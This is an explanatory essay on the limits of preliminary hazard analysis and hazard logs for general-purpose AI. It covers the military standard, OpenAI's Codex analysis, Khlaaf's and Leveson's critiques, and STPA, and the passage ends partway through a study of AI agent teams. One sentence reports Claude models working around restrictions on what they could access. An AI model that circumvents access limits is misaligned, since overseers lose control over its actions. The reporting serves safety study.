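# Criticisms of preliminary hazard analysis and hazard logs for general-purpose AI

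## How hazards are listed and logged, and how OpenAI did it for Codex

Preliminary hazard analysis is a safety engineering method used early in the design of a system. Engineers list the conditions that could lead to harm, rate each one, and propose measures against it. They enter the results in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its rating, its controls and the evidence that the controls work. The US armed forces have had a written standard for this kind of work since 1969.

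In the 2020s researchers began to apply the method to AI models, including general-purpose ones. These can do many kinds of task, most of them chosen by users rather than the developer. Several safety engineers think the method, as usually practised, suits such models poorly. Two of the main critics are Heidy Khlaaf, who works on the safety of software and AI, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents. Both want engineers to keep doing hazard analysis, but differently.

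### The military standard

The usual reference for the vocabulary is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. It has been amended once, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version, Change 1 of 27 September 2023, as the active edition. The amendment mostly added provisions on harm to civilians, according to Hales (2023) in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The 2012 text therefore remains a fair guide to the definitions and rating tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might draft a replacement, 882F.

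The Department defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" (or a series of events) ending in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. It calls the event a mishap, and risk is the mishap's severity combined with its probability. A fuel line that runs past a hot exhaust is a hazard even if nothing ever catches fire. The risk depends on how bad a fire would be and how likely one is.

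Soon after a project begins, the contractor lists each potential hazard and its causes, drawing on accident reports, old hazard logs and lessons from similar systems. The preliminary hazard analysis then adds an initial rating for each hazard and possible measures to address it. The Department provides twenty headings to work through, including energy sources, software, the operating environment, human error and malfunctions.

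To rate a hazard, the analyst picks a severity class from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible) and a probability class from A (frequent) to E (improbable), or F if the designers have eliminated the hazard. Improbable generally means less than one chance in a million, though analysts may use verbal descriptions where they have no data. The two classes form a code such as 1E, which many engineers call a hazard risk index, and a matrix converts each code into a risk level. In the Department's matrix, 1E is Medium.

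All of this goes into what the Department calls a hazard tracking system, which is its version of the hazard log. Each entry covers:

- the hazard, its causes and its effects, and the hardware or software version they apply to;
- the initial rating and the rating the project hopes to reach;
- the measures chosen, and the method for verifying them;
- who accepted the remaining risk, and when;
- a history of every change to the entry.

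An official with the right authority must accept the risk before anyone exposes people to it. If later accidents or user reports show that the risk is higher than the analysts thought, an official must accept it again. The log is supposed to stay open for the life of the system, so critics who treat it as a document filed at the design stage and forgotten are criticizing bad practice more than the standard.

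### What an analyst has to know first

The Department's definition of a system reflects the procedure's assumptions. It describes an arrangement of equipment, people and data needed "to perform a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". Analysts look for hazards by starting from the intended use and setting, so they need to know both. They also need a fair idea of what the system can and cannot do, since otherwise they have no basis for calling one outcome frequent and another remote. Past accidents help only if earlier systems resemble the new one.

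The Department of the Air Force (2026) makes these demands more concrete in a May 2026 supplement for one of its engineering test centres, which still works to 882E. It tells analysts to describe a system's purpose, main components, energy sources, interfaces, operating location and environment, and to state their assumptions clearly. They must also attach every probability to a period of exposure, such as hours of operation or remaining service life, because the figure has no meaning without one. An engineer responsible for a pressure vessel can provide all of this, but the developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to describe its purpose and environment, and it isn't obvious whether the unit of exposure should be a query, a user, a year of deployment or something else.

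The scheme already suited ordinary software poorly. The Department warns in 882E that analysts cannot judge software risk from severity and probability alone, because they can rarely estimate how likely a given software function is to fail and cannot use historical data to do so. Instead, the standard combines severity with how much control the software has over hardware, rated on a five-step scale from autonomous control to no safety impact. The result determines how much checking the developers must do. If autonomous software could cause a catastrophe, for instance, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. This method does not require a failure rate, but somebody still has to know which hardware the software will control.

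### The Codex analysis

Codex was an OpenAI language model that wrote computer code from instructions in ordinary English. OpenAI had trained it further on public code from GitHub, and programmers used it through an API (an interface for other software) or GitHub's Copilot assistant. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf et al., 2022), which Khlaaf wrote with four co-authors from OpenAI, describes how OpenAI analysed Codex's hazards. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, class this work as preliminary hazard analysis adapted to AI.

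Codex had a narrower job than a general-purpose model, but one of the listed hazards was that users would get general, non-code output from it. The catalogue of harms was also meant to serve as a foundation for safety work on general-purpose language models.

The OpenAI team began with a capability evaluation, which tested what the model could do, not what harm it might cause. They concede that this order "may seem counter-intuitive", but explain that a traditional risk assessment already contains implicit knowledge of a system's capacities, limits and ways of failing. Nobody had that knowledge for large language models, so the team had to produce some before it could rate any hazards.

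The evaluation tested how complicated a specification Codex could turn into working code. Codex did fairly well on problems with two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It never correctly solved the harder problems in concurrency, where several processes run at once and must not interfere with one another. It worked best on tasks that fit inside a single function or module, and it could not handle the requirements for something like an aircraft. These results are for a 2021 model and are weak evidence about current ones. The method was also laborious because a human expert had to interpret and classify the outputs.

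With this baseline the team looked for hazards under six sources:

- applications of the model, including health, people's livelihoods, politics and safety-critical systems;
- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour accords with what its user intends;
- system design and implementation, such as the interface, the documentation and the origin of the data;
- regulatory and legal oversight;
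- defence and security;
- economic and environmental impacts.

This range is much broader than the military headings cover, and the authors found the standard severity classes too narrow for it. They kept four classes but rewrote their definitions.

| Severity class | What it covers in the Codex analysis |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", loss of the system, or serious environmental damage that nobody can reverse |
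| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential errors that affect many people; serious but reversible environmental damage |
| 3, major | Injury to a few people, or consequential errors that affect them; moderate, reversible environmental damage |
| 4, minor | Injury or error without long-term harm; minimal environmental damage |

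OpenAI's classes drop the Department's financial thresholds ($10 million of loss was enough for class 1) and add harms that work through information. Some of the new terms are very broad. The definition of direct harm includes emotional injury, the denial of important services, infringements of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures. Read literally, it would let an analyst put an abusive message in the same class as a death. OpenAI presumably did not intend this, but the classes leave a lot to the rater's judgment.

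The five probability classes come from the military standard: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they often had no quantitative data for assigning these classes, so they used the capability results to inform their estimates. They then assigned a decision to each combination of severity and probability.

| Hazard risk index | Decision |
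|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable, provided management reviews the risk |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable, and nobody needs to review it |

### One row of the table

The paper gives three simplified sample hazards. One concerns help with building safety-critical systems, including weapons. The trigger is a user giving Codex a high-level specification for an aerospace or weapons system and getting back code that does part of the job. The effect is that hostile states or political groups can build such systems more easily, and civilians or soldiers die or suffer harm as a result.

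The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable. It justified the E by saying that Codex could not yet write code beyond narrow tasks and tightly specified problems. Under the decision table, a 1E hazard is acceptable with management review.

That E differs somewhat from the E in the military standard, which describes how often a mishap will occur over the life of an item. Khlaaf and colleagues give no exposure period and no estimate of how many people might try. They based their E on the model not being good enough to be of much use to anyone who did. This seems a reasonable basis for a rating when no accident data exist, and it is better than a guess. But it makes the probability class depend on the model's capability, which its developers were working to improve. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the risk "may increase as the model advances".

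They list two controls, rate limiting, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given time, and a limit on generating nested functions and helper functions, the small routines that larger programs call. They seem to have chosen the second because, in the evaluation, Codex occasionally wrote simple helper functions without a detailed design prompting it to. They thought this might be an early sign of the ability to build whole systems out of many parts.

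The row also lists continuous evaluation of Codex's capabilities, but in the verification column. This evaluation shows whether the rating and the controls still hold, though it blocks nothing by itself. It is arguably the most important item in the row, given what the E is based on.

After the controls, the rating becomes 3E, with severity lowered from catastrophic to major and probability unchanged. This is odd because rate limits and output restrictions make it harder to get a working weapons component out of Codex, but they don't make a finished weapon less deadly, so one would expect them to lower probability instead. In its supplement, the Department of the Air Force says that measures aimed at a cause usually lower probability, and measures aimed at an effect usually lower severity. It adds that in most cases no set of measures can lower severity by more than one class, and it calls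 for a written explanation of any larger drop. OpenAI lowered severity by two classes in the Codex row without giving an explanation.

Part of the problem may be that E is the lowest probability level on the paper's scale. The scale omits the Department's class F, which is for eliminated hazards and would not have applied because this hazard remained. Since the probability rating could not go any lower, any improvement had to appear as a change in severity. One could also defend the 3 on the grounds that a user who can extract only fragments of code can do only limited damage with them, though the paper does not make that argument. In the other two sample rows, on biased code and on code that repeats a user's bugs, the controls lower the probability as expected, and the rating changes from 2B to 2C.

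The change from 1E to 3E also makes no difference to the decision, because both codes fall in the band that is acceptable with management review. The example is simplified, so it can't support strong conclusions, and the authors say that how far each control lowers the index is an open question. Still, a reader who saw only the two codes would think the controls had achieved something definite, and the row contains no evidence of how much they achieved.

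Three objections to this way of working apply to general-purpose models. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that analysts can't properly list a model's risks until someone has defined what the model will be used for. Leveson objects that many accidents come from interactions among parts that are all working as specified, so a list of parts and their failures will miss them. Koessler and Schuett extend this objection to AI catastrophes. The third objection is that a model's capabilities can change after analysts have listed and rated its hazards.

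## Khlaaf's objection: risks cannot be listed until uses are defined

Eight months after the Codex analysis appeared, its first author criticized it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf kept most of the earlier method, including the severity classes and the hazard risk index, and recommended building on the military standard. But she thought the earlier paper lacked a way to search for hazards in a model with no fixed purpose.

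### Why the existing methods fall short

Many AI researchers use the word "safety" to mean alignment with human intentions or values. Engineers call a statement of what people want a system to do a requirement, and Khlaaf treats alignment as one kind of requirement. Safety concerns harm to people, property or the environment, and a system can cause harm while meeting every requirement. Suppose an employer asks for software that ranks applicants by how closely they resemble current staff. If the software does this perfectly, it will probably discriminate against the kinds of people the firm has not hired before. The hazard comes from the request itself, so an analyst who checks only whether the software does what was asked won't find it.

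A developer could respond by making harmlessness part of the intent. Khlaaf replies, rightly it seems, that somebody must still assess the risks, since even well-meant specifications can have harmful effects that their writers did not foresee. Her claim that alignment should not count as part of safety is harder to accept. Her own definition of safety covers harm from failed attempts to carry out an intent, and a model that does something other than what its user asked for looks like an example.

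Some AI researchers had borrowed failure modes and effects analysis from hardware engineering. Engineers using it go through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. The method suits hardware because parts break at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because of mistakes in its design, such as letting two processes change the same variable at once, and these mistakes remain until someone changes the design. Measuring random failures won't reveal such systematic faults.

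Software engineers deal with the problem by using stricter techniques for the functions where failure would be worse. Khlaaf doubted that this would be enough for AI models. In 2023 developers had no equivalent for many of the usual techniques, such as static analysis (checking code without running it), and a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She said analysts also need methods such as Leveson's STPA to find hazards in the interactions among subsystems.

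Methods from computer security, such as threat modelling, are poorly suited to this purpose because they examine how an outsider could harm the system rather than how the system could harm people outside it. Khlaaf would still include threat modelling in a wider safety analysis, because an attacker who manipulates a model can use it to hurt people.

Catalogues of AI harms come closer to a hazard list. Khlaaf cites one on language models that Laura Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021. An analyst can learn from an entry such as discrimination or false information what kind of harm to look for, but not how it would come about in a hospital's triage system, how bad the consequences would be there, or how likely they are. Khlaaf finds a similar fault in the six hazard sources of the Codex framework, which she helped to write. An analyst given the heading "applications", for example, still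 has to identify the applications, and Khlaaf calls the sources too general to support a systematic search.

### The missing operating envelope

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system should work safely. General-purpose models don't have one, and Khlaaf argues that this has made their risk and safety "intractable due to the sheer number of applications" and the risks that come with them.

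Trying to fill in a log entry shows why. Suppose a model sometimes gets a number wrong. The error would lose somebody a point in a pub quiz, but it could kill a patient if it occurred in a calculation for an infusion pump. No single severity class fits both cases, even if the error is equally frequent in each.

Khlaaf compares general-purpose AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specified airworthiness requirements and do not certify a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it would be equally unproductive to insist on evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task before assessing any one use of it. Khlaaf and Myers West repeated the comparison in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military AI. They objected to treating models' scores on puzzles and other generic tasks as evidence that the models were fit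 to help command forces or find targets.

The analogy holds in that regulators don't certify a machine without knowing what kind of machine it is. It is imperfect because aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, so engineers can assess some components before they know every system that will contain them. Even then, an engine has a stated job and operating limits.

### Five categories, and one assessment per use

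As a remedy, Khlaaf proposes adapting the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars, to AI systems in general. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which designers intend a system to work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that drives safely in those conditions may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so the description shows where the evidence of safety applies. Khlaaf's version has five categories.

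| Category | Top-level entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 | Human health; law; finance and economics; security and defence |
| Users and agents | 8 | End user; model owner; data subject; human in the loop |
| Vector (the route by which a harm arises or spreads) | 6 | Data; model; interface; software infrastructure |
| Protected characteristics | 19 | Age; disability; race; religion or belief |
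| Assets | 7 | Computing power; data; money; staff |

Some entries divide further. "Human in the loop" has nine possible roles, including "warm body", because designers often add a human supervisor without saying what that person should do, and the vagueness hides risks.

The analyst first picks an application and a level of detail, which might be the product specification, the architecture or day-to-day operation. Teams with backgrounds in law, policy, security and engineering must then consider every category and subcategory, even those that don't look like risks, and look for hazards that arise from combinations of them. They rate each hazard with an index, propose measures against it, and rate it again once the measures are in place, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains. If people will use a general-purpose model in several fields, each intended use needs its own assessment,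 because the same harm can have different causes and consequences in each.

Only the first two categories closely resemble a car's design domain. Protected characteristics and assets describe who or what could be harmed, and vectors describe how. The scheme is therefore more useful for prompting analysts to look for hazards than for setting a boundary on use. An analyst might use it to consider disabled users of a legal tool, for instance, but the five lists don't specify where a system must stop working, so whoever deploys the system has to define those limits.

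One sample entry concerns a neural network that checks skin images for cancer. The hazard is training data that does not properly represent some groups, and the trigger is someone using the classifier on skin that isn't white. The effect is a higher risk that the classifier will miss a cancer or call it benign. Khlaaf fills in the five categories as human health, end user, training data, race and data, and she rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable.

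The entry shows why the categories are useful. An analyst with only the heading "system design" might not consider skin colour, but one who had to fill in a field for protected characteristics probably would. The rating is less convincing. A missed cancer can kill, which would seem to put the hazard in class 1, and the entry contains no reason for the B. The classifier also has only one use, which its developers knew before the analysis began, so the example doesn't show how the method would work for a model with thousands of uses.

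### How many places to look

Khlaaf doesn't count the combinations that the categories produce, but the lists are short enough to multiply. Taking one top-level entry from each list other than applications gives

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384

combinations for a single application, and 17 × 6,384 = 108,528 over all the applications. With the finer subdivisions, such as the nine roles for a human in the loop, the total rises to 614,992.

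Each combination is a place to look for hazards, and most will contain none. Some combinations overlap (birth appears twice among the protected characteristics), and a sensible team would handle them in blocks. But the count leaves out hazards that can involve two characteristics or several kinds of user. At one minute per top-level combination, a single analyst would need just under three working weeks for one application and about 45 weeks for all 17. A minute is not long to think about a hazard, but a large developer could afford the work even at ten minutes each.

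The multiplication alone doesn't make the task intractable. The bigger difficulty is that the 17 applications are broad categories. Human health, for example, includes skin-cancer screening, drug doses, therapy and hospital rotas. Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, but nobody has a complete list of those uses. Her remedy makes the analysis manageable for a known use but does little for uses that nobody has named.

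### Uses that the developer did not choose

Developers of general-purpose models could fairly object that they don't choose how people use their models. A company can release a chatbot as a writing aid and find people asking it about chest pains. Assessing each intended use separately requires someone who intends the use and can assess it beforehand. A hospital that buys a triage system can make that assessment, but someone at home asking a chatbot about chest pains won't.

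Part of the answer is that most uses don't need such a thorough analysis. Later in 2023, Khlaaf responded to a US government consultation on AI accountability. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, she wrote that the methods of safety-critical engineering would be too rigorous for applications that are not mission-critical. She thought AI rules should mostly follow the practice of a system's sector, with design domains specific to each sector. A hospital would follow medical standards and a bank financial ones, and a business with a low-harm application might set its own limit on acceptable risk.

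This would greatly reduce the burden. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, where the same person may ask for a limerick and then for the right dose of a child's medicine. The developer doesn't know in advance which sector the chatbot will be used in.

Cars and text models also differ in a way that Khlaaf doesn't discuss. A self-driving car can often use its map, position and cameras to detect that it is leaving its domain, and if snow starts to fall it can slow down or stop. A text interface has no obvious equivalent. The danger of a question about poisons depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer, and a novelist, a nurse and a murderer might all type the same words. Software can screen requests for warning signs, but it can't directly measure the user's identity or intent.

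A developer can still try to limit how a model is used by forbidding certain uses in its terms, filtering requests or restricting the tools the model can use. These measures narrow the analysis only if they work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which its Claude models worked around restrictions on what they could access.

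An analyst who relies on a boundary therefore needs a plan for when the system crosses it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) addresses this in its outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. One branch of the argument deals with the system inside its defined context, and a separate branch has to show that the system remains safe enough outside it.

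### Upstream and downstream analysis

In that paper, McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, mainly ask how developers and deployers could divide the work. The developers' side, which they call upstream, covers a model's general capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. Downstream analysis is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance and switch it back on from a safe distance.

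McDermid and colleagues have practical reasons for wanting to know the context. One standard for cars allows engineers to analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that manufacturers could fit in several arrangements, such as one at each wheel or only at the rear. The researchers report that dealing with all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. Covering every possible use of a language model must be far harder.

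This supports Khlaaf, but it doesn't mean developers can leave everything to deployers, who usually know much less about how a model goes wrong. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers pass on "deviation classes", general ways a model can depart from what its users intend. One is distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data. A company that trained a self-driving system on French roads could then check whether German road signs differ in ways that might lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

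The idea is based on HAZOP, a team method that uses prompt words such as "omission" and "too much" to find deviations from a process's intended operation. McDermid and colleagues describe the extension to general-purpose models as speculative, because "deviation" has a clear meaning only where a system has a tightly defined job. This is a version of Khlaaf's objection, since an analyst can't say what counts as a deviation without first knowing what the model should be doing. McDermid and colleagues also think that analysts could not do the work by hand at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI, and they want software to help, possibly including AI models that search for deviations.

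Some people use general-purpose models directly, with no deployer in between. McDermid and colleagues propose that national AI regulators concentrate on those uses, because an agency responsible for a single sector, such as shipping, has neither the legal power nor the capacity to deal with risks outside that sector.

Meanwhile, more developers have adopted frontier safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

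Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when analysts combine them with systematic safety thinking, but say the results are not hazards specific to any context. They complain that developers promise to prevent a "catastrophe" without defining the word or giving a numerical threshold. They also object to developers deciding how much risk the public should bear.

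The complaint about vagueness is fair, but assessing only intended uses leaves a serious gap around misuse, because no deployer will list helping terrorists as an intended use. If a publicly available model can give real help with a weapon, that is a hazard by the military definition, and the Codex team logged it as one. Khlaaf and Myers West rightly point out that people have always misused new technologies, but that doesn't mean separate assessments of each intended use will catch the misuse. Some hazards seem to be present almost wherever outsiders can reach the model, and the developer is best placed to look for them.

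Researchers are still working on how to define a system's purpose and how to assess its downstream impact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes sections on both.

### Likelihood and thresholds

Khlaaf's method helps more with finding hazards than with rating them. Khlaaf does not cover how to estimate likelihood in the 2023 paper, and says that doing so will need new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. Yet likelihood often determines the decision. Under the Codex decision table, the skin-cancer hazard is unacceptable at 2B, a matter for upper management at 2C or 2D, and acceptable with review at 2E. A team could therefore follow the whole procedure and find the right hazard, but still not know whether to withdraw the classifier.

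In this case they could find out, roughly, by measuring how often the classifier misses cancers in patients with darker skin. They can do that because they know what the classifier is for and who its patients are. Defining the use therefore helps with estimating probabilities as well as with listing risks, which supports Khlaaf's objection, though she doesn't make this point herself. It is hard even to say which population to sample for a model that answers any question from anyone.

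Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to set explicit thresholds for acceptable risk after democratic deliberation, and technologists only to supply the measurements. Their precedent is nuclear power, for which Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf's position seems to have changed little since. In a November 2026 WIRED article listed on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she was still pointing to the established field of risk assessment. The page describes her as the institute's chief AI scientist.

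A numerical threshold is of little use without an estimated probability to compare with it, and in 2023 Khlaaf called making such estimates an open problem for AI. At least for weapons and critical infrastructure, she and Myers West can accept the consequence that nobody should deploy a model unless someone can show that it meets the threshold for that use. They think ordinary safety engineering would already rule out many AI systems for military work. It is much less clear what the threshold should be for a general chatbot, or who would have to show that the chatbot meets it.

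## Leveson's objection: accidents happen when no part has failed

Khlaaf argues that analysts can't list a model's risks without knowing its uses. Leveson's objection, that accidents can happen when every part works as specified, applies even to systems with known uses.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to Leveson's method of hazard analysis. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, the movement of the ferries caused the devices to disable all of the rental cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices, the cars and the ferries had all worked properly.

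Engineers can find a machine's weight by weighing each part and adding up the results, because a part weighs the same on a bench as it does in the machine. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers can analyze safety part by part only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and don't affect one another through feedback loops. Engineers must also be able to study the interactions two at a time. Older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software has allowed engineers to build systems that don't.

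### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, an accident model in which safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a controller issues control actions to a process. The controller may be a person, a program or a management team. It chooses actions based on its process model, which is its information or beliefs about the state of the process, and feedback keeps that model up to date.

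The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, contained such a loop. The controller was a program, and its control action was to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The process model recorded whether the craft had landed, based on feedback from sensors on its legs. According to Leveson and Thomas, the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements omitted it. No part had broken, but the process model wrongly recorded a landing, and the program shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

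STAMP also covers ordinary failures, since a broken sensor gives bad feedback too. Its treatment of risk departs further from the military standard. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety limits, not by severity and probability. One of the handbook's examples shows why she distrusts the probabilities. The manufacturer of an aircraft battery had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke. Still, an official who must accept or reject a risk needs some way to compare hazards, and "the power of the controls" is hard to rate on a scale.

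### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had briefly stopped the plant to replace the catalyst pellets and were restarting it, which involved warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, producing gas and raising the pressure. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, so an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and further heating produced more, until the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor burst.

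Leveson stresses that the protection devices worked as designed. Their design didn't allow for a runaway reaction during start-up.

The operators made things worse by adding heat when the reactor was already too hot. Leveson explains this through their process model, or what they believed about the state of the reactor. They thought it was starting up too slowly, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Nobody had trained them to carry out a start-up, and they regarded alarms and pressure swings as a normal part of one. The designers had set up the control software for normal running, so it gave the operators little help and did not stop the process.

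Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this to be true. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, even though the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites.

The explosion supports Leveson's account of how accidents happen, but it is weaker evidence for her method, STPA. If Shell had told an STPA team that the catalyst was unreactive, the team might well have believed it, as the plant's own analysts did. The plant needed someone to recheck that old claim.

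Leveson would address this too, by recording and monitoring the assumptions behind a hazard analysis. Process plants often treat leaks as an early warning, but she says leaks would not have revealed the growing risk in the major process accidents of recent decades. At Moerdijk, any change in the catalyst would have been a better indicator.

A hazard log is a good place for such a record. Each entry could state the facts its rating depends on, who checks them, and what change would reopen the entry. The Codex team came close to this when it listed continuous evaluation of the ability that one of its ratings depended on. But people can only monitor assumptions they have noticed. An analyst could easily have written down the assumption that the catalyst was unreactive, but might not have thought to add the assumption that operators could judge how fast a temperature was rising.

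### Failure-based methods and late assurance

Leveson objects to methods that explain accidents as chains of component failures, and to assessing safety after engineers have done most of the design. Late changes are expensive and can introduce new faults, so people come under pressure not to find serious problems, and the assessment becomes a formality. She cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe when it should have looked for unsafe features.

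Leveson wants hazard analysis to begin before a detailed design exists, so that it can influence the requirements. Preliminary hazard analysis already starts early and looks beyond malfunctions. Her criticism therefore applies less to the initial list of hazards than to the steps that often follow, in which analysts search for causes part by part (a practice Khlaaf also criticizes for software) and assign each hazard a probability.

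This advice is harder to follow for a general-purpose model. Before training begins, a developer can decide who will have the authority to stop a release, but it can't rate most hazards until it has tested the model's capabilities, as was the case with Codex.

Leveson's 2026 paper mentions AI only briefly, predicting that its use in process control will make automated equipment even harder for people to supervise. Other researchers, including Roel Dobbe in 2022 and Koessler and Schuett in 2023, had already applied her ideas to AI more broadly.

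### The four steps of STPA

STPA turns the STAMP model into a procedure:

1. The people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. They work out scenarios that would explain why each unsafe control action might occur.

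Suppose a pharmacy chain offers an assistant that uses another company's general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about medicines. The loss is harm to a customer, and the hazard is the assistant giving out wrong doses with no pharmacist checking them. A manager uses test scores and pharmacists' reports to decide when to switch to a new version of the model. The control action is approving the new version, and in the third step the analyst asks four questions about it.

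| Question | Possible unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the manager does not give approval? | Customers keep using an old version with a known dosing error that the new one corrects |
| What if the manager gives it? | The new version is better on average but worse at children's doses |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The manager approves the version before pharmacists have finished testing it |
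| What if it lasts too long or ends too soon? | The approval stays in force after the developer has altered the model without changing its name |

The second row illustrates the fourth step. The manager believes the new version is safer because its test score has gone up. But most of the test questions concern adults, so the score rose even though performance on children's doses declined, and complaints from parents will take weeks to arrive. The test software has run correctly and the manager has followed the procedure. The chain could require a separate children's score before any approval. The last row is much like the catalyst at Moerdijk. To address it, the chain could record the assumption that the model stays the same between approvals and check it regularly.

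Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) write in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that the handbook presents the four questions as a complete list. Even if the list is complete, it only supplies categories, so somebody at the pharmacy chain still has to think of specific cases, such as those involving children.

### Comparisons with HAZOP

Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation done by then, STPA had found all the scenarios the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. They cited presentations at MIT workshops. Leveson's 2026 paper is more cautious, at least about HAZOP, the prompt-word method. She says that very few scientific comparisons exist, and that many of the published ones compare experienced HAZOP teams with beginners in STPA.

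The comparison she rates most highly is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. By her account, an expert HAZOP team analysed the system before it started operating, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team generated 436 actions but missed the need to close a seal gas supply valve when the methanator unit shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

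An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant started operating. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and was less familiar with the plant, but it still anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections the plant later needed. The HAZOP team had also given too little attention to missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers and operators' mistaken beliefs about the automation.

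This is an impressive result, and it is more credible because the STPA team did not know about the fire. But it comes from one plant, which the researchers apparently chose because its HAZOP had missed something. Because the study started from an accident that HAZOP missed, it could show STPA doing better on that accident but could not show the reverse. A fairer test would also include accidents that a HAZOP had anticipated and check whether STPA finds them too. Leveson doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is hard to tell how many were unhelpful. Her reference list also appears to include John Thomas, her co-author on the handbook, among the study's authors, though she doesn't say who was on the STPA team.

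Heikkilä and colleagues got a less favourable result for STPA when they studied a planned container terminal where driverless carriers would share roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two applied HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, partly because HAZOP's prompt words, such as "early" and "late", closely resemble STPA's four questions. The researchers could not say that either method was clearly better.

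Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA has an advantage in principle because it can deal with a design that is itself dangerous, whereas HAZOP analysts assume the intended design is safe and look for departures from it. But they found it very difficult to draw a control structure without a detailed description of the system, which partly undercuts the claim that STPA works before a detailed design exists. STPA also required more knowledge of the method than HAZOP did, and neither method helped them decide which hazards mattered most. The study was small and relied on the participants' impressions. Only one member of the STPA team had used the method before, which is the kind of mismatch Leveson complains about.

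Neither study shows that HAZOP is better. Together they suggest that STPA is worth adding when analyzing a highly automated system, but they don't establish that it can replace the older methods. Both concern industrial equipment with a known purpose.

### Teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that interactions matter for AI. It compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In effect, this tested whether a component behaves the same alone as in a group, which is one of the conditions for part-by-part analysis.

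Each team had one manager and eight coders. The manager split a programming job into eight pieces and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message one another. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

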